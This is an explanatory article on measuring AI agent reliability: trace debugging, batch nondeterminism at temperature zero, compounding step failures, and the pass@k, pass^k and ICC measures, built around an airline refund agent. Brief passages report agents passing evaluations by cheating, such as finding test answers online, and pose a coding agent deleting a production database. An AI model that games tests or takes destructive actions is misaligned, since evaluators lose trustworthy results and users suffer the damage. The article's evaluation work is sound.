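# Evaluating AI agents whose results vary from run to run: failure rates and trace debugging

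## What is an agent run, and what are the two ways to study its failures?

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act in repeated steps. The model proposes an action, such as a database query or an edit to a file. The software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. Companies use agents to write code, search the web and answer customers. An agent can complete a task in the morning and fail at the same task in the afternoon, even when nobody has changed its instructions or tools.

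Engineers and evaluators mostly study such failures in two ways. They run the agent many times on the same task and count the failures to estimate how often it fails, or they read the record of a run step by step to find what went wrong.

### A refund request, twice

Take an airline's customer-service agent. A customer writes that a flight left three hours and twenty minutes late and asks for the $180 fare back. The airline refunds even non-refundable tickets when a flight leaves more than three hours late. One attempt might go like this:

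1. The model receives the customer's message, its standing instructions and a list of tools. It outputs a call to the booking tool.
2. The software runs the query and returns the record: fare $180, ticket type "non-refundable", delay 3 h 20 min.
3. The model calls the policy tool and gets back the text of the three-hour rule.
4. The model calls the refund tool for $180, and the tool confirms the payment.
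5. The model writes to the customer that the money is on its way, and the loop ends.

The software does not fix this order. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model's output at each step may revise a plan, take an action or prepare an answer, and whatever the tools return feeds into the next step. The loop stops when the model submits its answer or the attempt reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A loop can take anywhere from a handful of calls to thousands of steps.

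Now the same agent receives the same request again. This time the model reads "non-refundable" in the booking record, never calls the policy tool, and refuses the request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a similar agent that approves three of five identical refund requests and denies the other two. Some of the variation comes from randomness in how a model picks its words, and some comes from elsewhere in the system.

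### The parts of a run

The software around the model is the *scaffold*. It supplies the prompts, tools and any memory, and it carries out the actions. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent always means testing the model and scaffold together. If the airline rewrites the instructions or adds a tool, it has a different agent, even if the model is the same. Many papers call the scaffold a harness, but the *evaluation harness* is a separate system that launches the tests, records them and collects the scores.

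A *task* is a fixed starting point plus a criterion for success. Here it consists of the customer's message, the contents of the booking database, the policy, and the requirement that the customer end up with a $180 refund. A *run* is one complete attempt at the task by one agent. The tester has to reset the database before a second run, or the first refund would still be in it.

The *trace* records, in order, what the model wrote during a run, which tools it called with which arguments, and what the tools returned. Software can collect it without changing the agent's own code. For example, *AgentTether* (2026), a paper on diagnosing agent failures, describes wrapping the functions that send requests to the model so that they also copy each request and response into the trace as it happens. The paper then groups these events into units, one per decision. Each unit contains the model's input,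 its written reasoning, its action, and the feedback it received. In the refusal above, the decisive unit contains the booking record, a sentence or two about the ticket type, and a reply to the customer, but not the policy text.

Finally, a *grader* decides whether the run succeeded. It can be a program, a person or another language model. Anthropic distinguishes a run's transcript from its outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. An agent may write that it has sent a refund when no refund exists, so the grader should check the database. The grader also determines what counts as a failure. Suppose that in a third run the model skips the policy tool but pays the $180 anyway. A grader that checks only the payment would pass this run, but one that also requires a policy lookup would fail it. Graders can make mistakes too, and Kirgis and colleagues recommend including the grader's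 input, rubric and decision in the record.

Terms vary between papers. Anthropic calls a run a "trial" and uses "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms for "transcript". *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) calls a task an "instance" and a run a "sample". *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), which is about agents that operate ordinary programs by clicking and typing, calls a run an "execution". "Attempt" and "rollout" are also common terms for a run.

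### Why one trace is usually enough for ordinary software

Suppose the airline had written a conventional refund program instead. The program rounds the delay down to whole hours, so 200 minutes becomes 3, and then checks whether the result is greater than 3. Because it isn't, the program refuses the refund, and it will refuse the same request every time.

Debugging relies on this. In the textbook chapter *Debugging*, Ko distinguishes a defect (the faulty code, here the line that drops the minutes) from a fault (the wrong state it produces, a stored delay of 3) and a failure (the wrong behavior, a refusal). To reproduce the failure, the developer first looks for inputs that cause it. The developer then cuts those inputs down to the smallest set that still triggers the failure and traces it back to the code. The same inputs later serve as the test of the repair.

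So the developer changes the line, submits the same request again, and sees a refund. In the lecture slides *Fixing the Defect*, Zeller makes the inference programmers make every day, that the defect caused the failure because the failure has gone. Zeller also warns against "ignorant surgery". A programmer could make the failure disappear by adding a line that approves this particular booking number, but the rounding error would remain for everyone else. Even with perfectly repeatable software, then, a successful rerun shows that the change made the difference, but the programmer has to understand the code to know whether it was the right change.

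Ordinary software is not always repeatable. Programs whose parts run at the same time can fail or succeed depending on the order in which those parts happen to run, and programmers have long complained of "flaky" tests that pass and fail with no change to the code. But engineers can often control this variation. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) presents rr, a debugging tool designed with the developers of the Firefox browser in mind. The tool relies on processors being mostly deterministic. It draws a boundary around a program, records every input that crosses the boundary and every source of chance inside it, and feeds them back during replay. It also lets only one thread of the program run at a time and records when it switches between them. The replayed program then goes through the same instructions as the original, with almost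 exactly the same contents in memory. Once rr has recorded a bug that appears once in a thousand runs, a developer can replay it as often as needed.

### What changes when the model chooses the path

The refund agent's code names a model, lists three tools and contains some instructions, but no line of it determines whether a customer gets a refund. Chase (2026), in *In software, the code documents the app. In AI, the traces do*, concludes that developers have to look in traces for what they used to look for in code, because the model makes the decisions while the agent runs. Chase writes for LangChain, which sells software for inspecting traces and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the description of the code is accurate. Reading the refund agent's code shows that the agent can look up the policy, but not whether it will.

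An *execution graph* makes the difference plain. It has a node for each event in a run and an arrow wherever one event fed into another. In the successful run, arrows lead from the booking record and the policy text to the refund, and from the refund to the reply. The refusal has a single arrow, from the booking record to the reply. Each graph is correct for its own run, but someone who had only the first would conclude that this agent consults the policy before it decides, and someone who had only the second might not suspect that a policy tool exists.

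*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers design such systems, distinguishes three things that are easily confused. The *template* is the reusable design, which fixes what the system may do. The *realized graph* is the structure that a particular run used. The *execution trace* is the sequence of states, actions, observations and costs that the run produced. The conventional refund program's template contains the whole decision rule, and one execution shows how it treats a given input, whereas the agent's template does not specify the rule.

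An agent's code can fix more or fewer of the steps in advance. The airline could hard-code the sequence, so that the software always fetches the booking and then the policy, and asks the model only for a yes or no. The graph would then have the same shape in every run, and one trace would show it, though the model's answer could still differ between runs.

Someone with a failed trace therefore has to ask what caused the failure, a question that hardly arises with the rounding error. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), who favor debugging from traces, say in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that the failure may reflect a genuine defect, an accident of sampling, a condition in the environment, or some mixture of these. Rerunning the agent once does not show which. If the developer adds the instruction "always check the policy before refusing" and the next run ends in a refund, the repair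 may have worked. But the old agent approved three requests out of five without that instruction, so the refund could also be chance.

### Counting runs

Statistical characterization treats each run as a draw from a distribution. In the notation of Milletarì and Kundu, who work at Microsoft, a fixed agent facing a task *x* produces a trace *y* with probability π(*y* | *x*). The grader returns *r*(*x*, *y*) = 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The success rate of the task is the average of the grader's verdict over all the traces the agent might produce:

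*p*(*x*) = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)], with *y* drawn from π(· | *x*).

For a given task, this *p* is fixed but unknown, and the outcome of each run is random. With *C* successes in *N* runs, the natural estimate of *p* is *C*/*N*. Three refunds in five requests give 0.6, but five runs provide only a rough estimate. The value of *p* depends on the agent, the task and the grader, so it can change with a different agent, a reworded prompt or a stricter grader.

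Running an agent repeatedly shows how often it fails, and a single run is a very poor estimate of that rate. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a pass that would hold only one time in five as luck that the score records as competence. Repeated runs also distinguish agents with the same average score. Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent that always succeeds on a fixed 60% of its tasks with one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task. Over ten tasks, both have an expected score of six. The first agent's owner can find the four bad tasks and send them to a human, but the second's can't know in advance which request will go wrong and should worry more about measures such as pass^k, the probability that all *k* runs of a task succeed.

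A failure rate doesn't show what happened inside the runs. The two refusals in five runs might both come from a skipped policy lookup, or one might come from a booking tool that timed out, but the grader's five verdicts would be the same. A polite refusal also counts the same as a run in which the agent cancels the customer's return flight. Milletarì and Kundu write that their analysis supports the evaluation of failure severity but doesn't replace it.

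### Reading a run

Trace-based debugging tries to explain why a particular run failed. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) describes a method that turns a trace, often of a failure, into a graph of events and ranks the events by how likely each was to have decided the result. The method does not attempt the task again. The usual aim of trace-based debugging is *failure attribution*, which means naming the step or component responsible. Huo and colleagues also ask when the failure became inevitable.

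Trace debugging tries to find where a run went wrong and, with more difficulty, why. In the refund case, the error looks easy to locate because the model replied without having seen the policy, but its cause is open to argument. One reader would blame the model for not checking the policy. Another would blame the instructions, which didn't require a check, and a third would blame the booking tool, which labels a ticket "non-refundable" even though the airline will refund it. Each explanation suggests a different repair. Longer runs are harder to debug because a bad decision early on may do no visible damage until dozens of steps later.

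Kirgis and colleagues respond to the main objections to reading traces. One is that only outcomes matter, so a success by an unexpected route still counts. They reply that a test is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. This seems right. A refund agent that pays out without looking at the policy would pass this test, then wrongly pay the next customer, whose flight was only an hour late. Another objection is cost, since long traces need language models to read them, those models make mistakes, and the money might be better spent on more runs or more tasks. Kirgis and colleagues answer that close reading of a few logs yields more than additional runs would. That can hardly be true in general. The airline can't learn from a single trace whether the agent refuses one eligible customer in five or one in fifty. It needs more runs for that, although fifty more verdicts would not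 reveal that the model skipped a lookup.

### Who needs to know what

A developer has to find where a run went wrong before deciding what to change. But when users complain that the agent has got worse, a team without systematic tests can't tell a real decline from noise, which Anthropic describes as "flying blind". The developer of the refund agent needs the trace to work out a repair, and the success rates before and after the repair to find out whether it helped.

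A buyer, here the airline, cares more about how often the agent fails, and cares more about its own customers' requests than those in a public benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues note that if two passengers with the same delay get different answers, the company risks damage to its reputation and possibly a lawsuit. In their deployment checklist, Huo and colleagues tell organizations to base acceptance criteria on distributions of outcomes or properties of traces, not single outputs. They also tell them to keep the traces, because otherwise nobody can investigate a complaint, and to decide beforehand which actions need a person's approval.

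A run that passed may still worry a safety evaluator. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an agent that handles a booking change correctly but skips the identity check because the caller gave a booking number. The caller was the real customer, so no harm followed, and a grader that checks only the booking would pass the run. But an impostor could use the same gap. Agents can also pass by cheating, such as by finding a test's answers online. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how its evaluators used AI tools to search transcripts for cheating in their own tests. For some purposes, a few cases are enough. One trace in which a coding agent deletes a production database proves that the agent can do it. An evaluator who must advise on whether to release the agent also has to estimate how likely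 a deletion is, which requires knowing how many runs had none.

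## Why does the same agent succeed on one run and fail on the next?

The refund agent's two runs began with the same message, tools and booking record, so something else must have made their results differ. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, an overview of research on the problem, lists four possible causes: the way a model samples its words, the hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure. The first three change what the agent does, while the evaluation procedure can change the verdict on the same run, as when a language model grades one trace twice and reaches different results.

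### Sampling

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It gives every possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ. The software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

*T* is the *temperature*. Suppose the refund agent has just read "non-refundable" and only two tokens are plausible, one that begins a policy lookup and one that begins a refusal, and the lookup token scores one point higher. The model starts a lookup 73% of the time at *T* = 1 and 88% of the time at *T* = 0.5, and the probability approaches 100% as *T* approaches zero. The model continues from whichever token it draws, so at *T* = 1 a refusal token with a 27% chance of being drawn can affect everything after it.

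### Why temperature zero is not enough

At temperature zero, the software picks the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. The same request should then always produce the same text, but it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why.

It starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, because the 0.1 vanishes next to such a large number, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A common theory is that the many cores of a graphics chip add their results in whatever order they happen to finish. Some programs do work that way, but Thinking Machines points out that the calculations behind text generation don't. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave identical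 results every time. The order changes for a different reason:

1. A server groups the requests it has received and processes them together as a batch. The busier the server, the larger the batch.
2. The routines that do the arithmetic choose their method by the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core can add up one request's numbers alone. In a small batch some cores would sit idle, so the routine splits a single sum between several cores and combines the parts at the end.
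3. The split changes the order of the additions, and with it the last digits of the totals.
4. The scores of the possible next tokens shift slightly. If two tokens were almost level at the top, they can change places.
5. The model continues from a different token, and from there on the texts can differ completely.

A server that received the same set of requests again would return the same answers, but each user controls only one of those requests and can't see the others.

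Thinking Machines asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs produced the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The company's remedy, *batch-invariant* inference, adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With it, all 1,000 texts were identical. It is slower, because some cores sit idle. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions, which the company had not tried hard to optimize.

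Batch invariance doesn't remove every source of variation. A different chip or software version can still change the model's numerical results, and above temperature zero the tester also has to fix the random seed. An airline that uses a model on another company's servers can't install the new routines. Repeatability also doesn't make an agent more reliable. The refund agent would always give the same answer to the same request, but it might consistently give the opposite answer to a customer who wrote "over three hours late" instead of "three hours and twenty minutes". Repeatability makes it much easier for a developer to reproduce a failure, as the replay tool rr does, but measuring the failure rate still requires trying many requests.

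### Tools, websites and simulated users

Even a repeatable model will behave differently if its tools return something different. Testers can prevent some of this variation. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 23 business programs, and before every run it locked the software versions and restored each program to a saved state. Testers can't do this with the live web. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) gave each run a fresh copy of its files but let web research tasks use live search. Because web pages change, its graders had to accept approximate matches.

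An agent can also fail because the service running its model fails. In a pilot by Khanal and colleagues, models on a free plan ran out of their daily quota after finishing the short tasks but before starting the long ones. The missing runs were therefore the hard ones, which inflated the apparent success rate by up to 15%. They count such outages as part of an agent's reliability. That makes sense for a buyer, but it is a poor basis for comparing models, since the same model might have run without trouble at another provider.

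Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a less visible case in a public collection of failed runs. In 26 of the 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Anyone who searched those traces for a reasoning error behind the answer would not have found one.

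Timeouts depend partly on how much memory and processor time the tester allows. They are hard to handle because a missing reply doesn't mean that the action failed. If the refund tool pays the customer but its confirmation gets lost, an agent that simply tries again pays twice, for a total of $360. Wang and colleagues report that on the UndoBench benchmark, naive retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

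Some tests add another source of chance by using a second language model to play the customer. One example is τ-bench, a well-known test of customer-service agents cited in *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026). The second model also samples its words, so it might mention the delay at once on one run and only when the agent asks on another. The measured success rate therefore depends on both the agent and the simulated customer, and either can cause a failure.

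### Sixty thousand runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much such variation matters for coding agents. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in an open-source project and automated tests check the result. They combined three models with two scaffolds:

- Qwen3-32B is a general model of medium size, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with further training for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model.
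- One scaffold was their own minimal design, which none of the models could have met in training. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview had trained in it.

They ran each pair at its developers' suggested temperature and at zero, ten times over all 500 tasks, which makes 60,000 runs.

The best and worst of an agent's ten scores under the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4%. At temperature zero, it scored between 19.8% and 25.2%, and its standard deviation rose from 1.4 to 1.8 points. Temperature zero did not reduce the spread in any of the pairs, and some standard deviations at that setting exceeded 1.5 points. A gain of two or three points between single runs may therefore be noise.

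Setting the temperature to zero lowered DeepSWE-preview's average in the minimal scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2's stayed near 63.5%. A tester who chooses temperature zero to make results repeatable may measure a worse agent than the one customers will use and still not get repeatable results.

These spreads understate how much the agents' results vary on individual tasks, because each score averages 500 tasks and good and bad luck largely cancel out. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five tries but only 15.5% all five times, so on about 37% of tasks it succeeded on some tries and failed on others.

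Bjarnason and colleagues then looked for the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. The median position was within about the first 1% of the trace. For DeepSWE-preview in the minimal scaffold, the median was token 5 at the suggested temperature and token 56 at temperature zero, so lowering the temperature to zero delayed the first difference but did not prevent it.

One example comes from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The task was to let programmers loop directly over a `Paginator`, the object that divides a long list into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with a plan to search for the `Paginator` class, and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. The first run then guessed a file and searched only there, while the second searched the whole directory.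 The guess was correct, but the first run failed because it inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. The second run read more of the surrounding code, found the right place and succeeded.

Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to the runs diverging at token 94. That is plausible, but a single pair of runs can't establish it. The first run had the right file open when it made the edit that caused it to fail, and another continuation from the same point might have made the edit correctly. Traces that diverge at token 5 may also differ only in phrasing for a long time afterwards.

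Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, found that the difference between successful and failed runs appears late. Lee used published traces from Toolathlon, in which 22 models each tried 108 office and programming tasks three times. In 22.5% of the model–task pairs, some runs succeeded and others failed. For those pairs, Lee compared the tools used in each run with the tools used in a majority of the task's successful runs. Halfway through, successful and failed runs matched that set about equally well, and a clear gap appeared only in the last quarter.

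This doesn't rule out an early cause, because Lee compared only the names of the tools. The two Django runs diverged when they called the same tool, a command line, with different search terms, and Lee's measure would have treated those calls as identical. Lee also attributes the mixed results to sampling alone, although Toolathlon's agents work with realistic software that could also have varied between runs.

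### Does a longer run fail more often?

If a run needs *n* steps, and each step succeeds independently with probability *q*, the run succeeds with probability *q*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 69-step run slightly less than half the time and a 100-step run about 37% of the time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls this a useful null model but not a confirmed law.

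Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to data from METR, an organization that measures task length by how long a human needs. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate halves over every stretch of length *h*:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The model predicts that the task length an agent can manage at 80% success is about 0.32 times the length it can manage at 50%. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

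In February 2026 Ord gave up the hypothesis. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports, a new analysis had fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*).

A *k* of 1 means the failure rate stays constant during a task, and a *k* below 1 means it falls as the task goes on. The value was below 1 for every AI model, mostly near 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on very short ones.

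METR's data record only whether whole runs succeeded on tasks of different lengths, so they can't establish that a run becomes safer as it proceeds. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with 99.9% success per step, and half are hard, with 97%. Over 50 steps the average success rate is 58%. Squaring that predicts 34% for 100 steps, but the true average is 48%, because almost all the runs that last that long are on easy tasks. The failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every run, a possibility Ord raised in 2025.

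Long tasks may also simply be harder. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, so an agent of strength *a* completes a task of length *d* with probability *a*/(*a* + *d*). This explains the data about as well as a model based on individual steps.

Testing the effect of task length requires keeping the kind of task the same. Wan and colleagues at the software company Postman built simulated web services and gave 19 models single subtasks and chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks. They predicted each model's success rate on a chain by multiplying its success rates on the single subtasks. For chains of two, the predicted and actual success rates were both 84%. For chains of 20, the predicted rate was 41% and the actual rate was 74%.

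Part of that gap comes from the grading. The grader checked only the final subtask and the earlier results that later ones depended on. Successful runs of the longest chains typically needed just 14 tool calls, so a chain of 20 subtasks took less work than 20 full tasks. The failures were also unevenly spread. In 77% of them, the agent did all the work correctly but then delivered a wrong or incomplete answer, and nearly all of these came from two of the simulated services. A longer chain gave agents more chances to meet one of a few difficult spots.

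Khanal and colleagues conclude the opposite, that success falls faster than *q*ⁿ. They support this with selected models. For instance, Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks. Their rule raises that rate to the fourth power to predict 33% success on long tasks, but the model solved only 22%. However, eight of their ten models did better on long tasks than the rule predicts. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model solved 63%, compared with a predicted 30%.

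### Recovery and linked errors

Agents sometimes recover from a mistake, although the *q*ⁿ model treats the first error as fatal. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used language models as judges to find the first mistake in each run. Of the runs with a mistake, 69.5% never recovered, and the remaining 30.5% went on to solve the task.

Wang and colleagues use a simple probability model to show how much recovering from errors can matter. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error. A run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good and a chance *r* of correcting the error. After 100 steps, about one run in ten has not failed if *r* = 0, compared with about six in ten if *r* = 0.25, although the agent makes new errors just as easily. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how two agents with the same error rate can have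 very different failure rates on long tasks.

The model also assumes that errors are independent. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right, 37% of 100-step runs have no errors when errors are independent, but 99% have none when all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs. For the same accuracy per step, bunching errors together therefore raises the share of error-free runs. Khanal and colleagues suggest that success falls faster than *q*ⁿ because a confused agent stays confused, but if one error is enough to make a run fail, later errors can't lower the success rate any further. For success to fall faster, runs with no errors so far would have to become more error-prone as they go on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step drops from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last, but that average includes runs that had already gone wrong.

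Where an agent can recover from mistakes, errors that lead to more errors still hurt its performance. Lee found that after an agent called a tool outside the usual set, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. However, an agent following an unusual but sound plan would show the same pattern, so these calls aren't necessarily mistakes. An experiment by Sinha and colleagues, described by Wang and colleagues, provides better evidence. When the experimenters inserted wrong answers into a model's record of its earlier work, its later accuracy fell.

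A single mistake can also cause several checks to fail. In one task from Shi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had to enter a client company in an accounting program. It also filled in a contact person's name, so the program created a private customer instead. The agent attached the invoices and the payment to that customer, saw the expected balance and moved on. The check for the company failed, as did four later checks that depended on it, and the agent lost 10 of the task's 33 points.

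Shi and colleagues nevertheless use the independent model to explain why agents so rarely finish their tasks, though it doesn't fit their results well. Under that model, even 95% success on each of 12 checks gives only 54% overall. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model they tested, earned about 44% of the available points. At that rate it would pass all 12 independent checks about once in 20,000 attempts, yet it completed four of the 106 tasks. Differences in difficulty between tasks explain some of this gap, and shared causes probably explain more. For the same reason, the airline has to run the whole task to find its agent's success rate, rather than test the booking lookup, the policy lookup and the payment separately and multiply the results.

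## How should results from repeated runs be summarised?

Suppose the airline runs its agent ten times on every task in a test set. The passes and failures form a grid, with a row for each task and a column for each run. The simplest summary is the share of all runs that passed. This estimates *pass@1*, the probability that a single run succeeds, averaged over tasks. But it doesn't show how the passes are distributed across tasks.

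### At least once, or every time

If a task's runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *k* runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and all *k* succeed with probability *p*ᵏ. Averaging these probabilities over all tasks gives *pass@k* and *pass^k* respectively. When *k* is 1, both equal pass@1, the average success rate. As *k* grows, pass@k rises towards the share of tasks that the agent can solve at all, and pass^k falls towards the share that it never fails.

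The older measure, pass@k, comes from research on code generation, where automated tests can check each candidate solution. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced its now-standard estimator. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, added pass^k to measure how reliably customer-service agents behave over repeated trials. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved fewer than half of their tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

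Testers don't know *p*, so they have to estimate both measures from *m* runs, of which *c* succeeded. Write C(*m*, *k*) for the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *m*. The estimates for one task are:

pass@k: 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k: C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

Say the refund agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs, and *k* is 3. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten runs. In only one are all three runs failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or 0.992. In 35, all three runs succeed, so the estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.292.

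Putting 7/10 straight into the original formulas gives 0.973 for pass@3 and 0.343 for pass^3. On average, this shortcut makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high, because it is equivalent to sampling the runs with replacement, so one success can count two or three times. Suppose a task has a true success rate of 0.5, so its true pass^2 is 0.25, and the tester runs it twice to estimate that value. The shortcut gives 0, 0.25 or 1, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so its average is 0.375. The standard estimator gives 1 when both runs succeed and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.25.

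That estimator can't give pass@k for *k* larger than the number of runs, so three runs per task give no pass@10. If an agent fails a task in all ten runs, the estimated pass@k is 0 for every *k* up to ten, even though the agent might solve the task one time in twenty. Estimates of pass^k are also unstable on small test sets. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) had agents play Chinese chess from 119 positions, three times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass@1 of 22.1%, a pass@3 of 38.7% and a pass^3 of 5.9%. Its pass^3 was exactly zero in about half of random ten-position subsets, so the figure should come with a confidence interval.

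A tester can also set a requirement between "at least once" and "every time". *Don't Pass@k* (2025) describes a measure of this kind, G-Pass@k, which requires a chosen fraction of the *k* runs to succeed. In the refund example, 98 of the 120 possible trios contain at least two successes, so the estimated probability of at least two successes in three runs is 0.817.

### Two agents that both score 50%

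The table compares two hypothetical agents with two of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten times over 500 tasks. The first hypothetical agent always solves the same half of its tasks and never solves the rest, while the second solves every task half the time.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 97% | 3% |
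| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in the minimal scaffold | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

The real agents lie between the two imaginary ones. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. Its actual pass@5 is lower and its pass^5 higher because it solves some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

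The same arithmetic shows why testers should calculate these measures for each task and then average them. Raising the overall success rate to the fifth power gives 3% for both imaginary agents, which is far too low for the first. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses this comparison as a check. When success rates vary, pass^k is always at least as high as the overall rate raised to the power *k*, so if the gap is large, testers should not treat all the runs as independent draws from one rate. Differences in task difficulty can cause the gap, as can anything else that several runs share, such as a prompt template or the state of a cache.

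Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound and pass^k a pessimistic one, and recommend reporting both alongside pass@1. The advice is good, but "bound" is too strong a word, because pass@10 would be higher than pass@5 for any agent that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The gaps between these measures also depend on the setup as well as the model. Allowing five tries instead of one raised Devstral-2's score by 12.7 points in the minimal scaffold at the model's suggested temperature, but by 24.9 points in R2E-Gym at temperature zero.

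### Which measure suits which job

pass@k fits work in which a failed attempt does no harm and something can recognize a success. A coding agent can attempt a repair five times if a good test suite then picks out the version that works.

How much retries help depends on the checker. Suppose an agent solves a hard task 20% of the time and retries until a checker accepts its work. The checker accepts every correct attempt, but also one in ten wrong attempts. As the number of retries grows, pass@k approaches 100%, but only 71% of accepted attempts are correct (0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1)), however many retries are allowed. Milletarì and Kundu add that retrying may be a poor strategy for long tasks, because each attempt uses so much time and computing power.

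The refund agent is a bad candidate for retries. A customer who receives a refusal may give up instead of trying again. The airline also has no program that recognizes a wrong refusal. If it had one, it would use it to make the decision. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a page by the Princeton group to which Rabanser belongs, how reliable an agent must be depends on whether a person reviews its output. Moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant whose user checks each suggestion. In customer service or database management, the page calls 90% success with unpredictable failures unacceptable.

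For unattended work, pass^k is usually the better guide, particularly when the same job recurs. If an agent compiles the same sales report every night, its pass^30 on that task is the chance of a month without a failure. But pass^k is easy to misread when the work is mixed. If 30 customers bring 30 requests drawn at random from the same mix as the test set, the chance that all of them go well is pass@1 raised to the 30th power, which is lower than pass^30 whenever tasks differ in difficulty. The expected number of failures depends only on pass@1. A pass^k close to pass@1 means that the airline's failures are concentrated in the same kinds of request.

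The choice of measure can also determine whether an improvement is visible. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, on about 500 tasks from five business settings. Training raised pass@1 by between 4 and 15 points in every setting. At pass@5 the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 it had almost disappeared. Training probably made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already solve sometimes. That would be a large gain for a company that gives each customer one try, but almost no help to a developer who can run each task twenty times and identify any correct result.

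### How much of the variation comes from the tasks?

Instead of picking a value of *k*, a tester can divide the variation in results into differences between tasks and differences between runs of the same task. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, do this with the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), which psychologists and medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements agree:

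ICC = *σ*ᵇ² / (*σ*ᵇ² + *σ*ʷ²).

Here *σ*ᵇ² is the variance of the success rate between tasks and *σ*ʷ² is the average variance within a task, which for pass–fail results is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). The agent that always solves the same half of its tasks has an ICC of 1 because all the variation comes from the tasks, while the agent that solves each task half the time has an ICC of 0.

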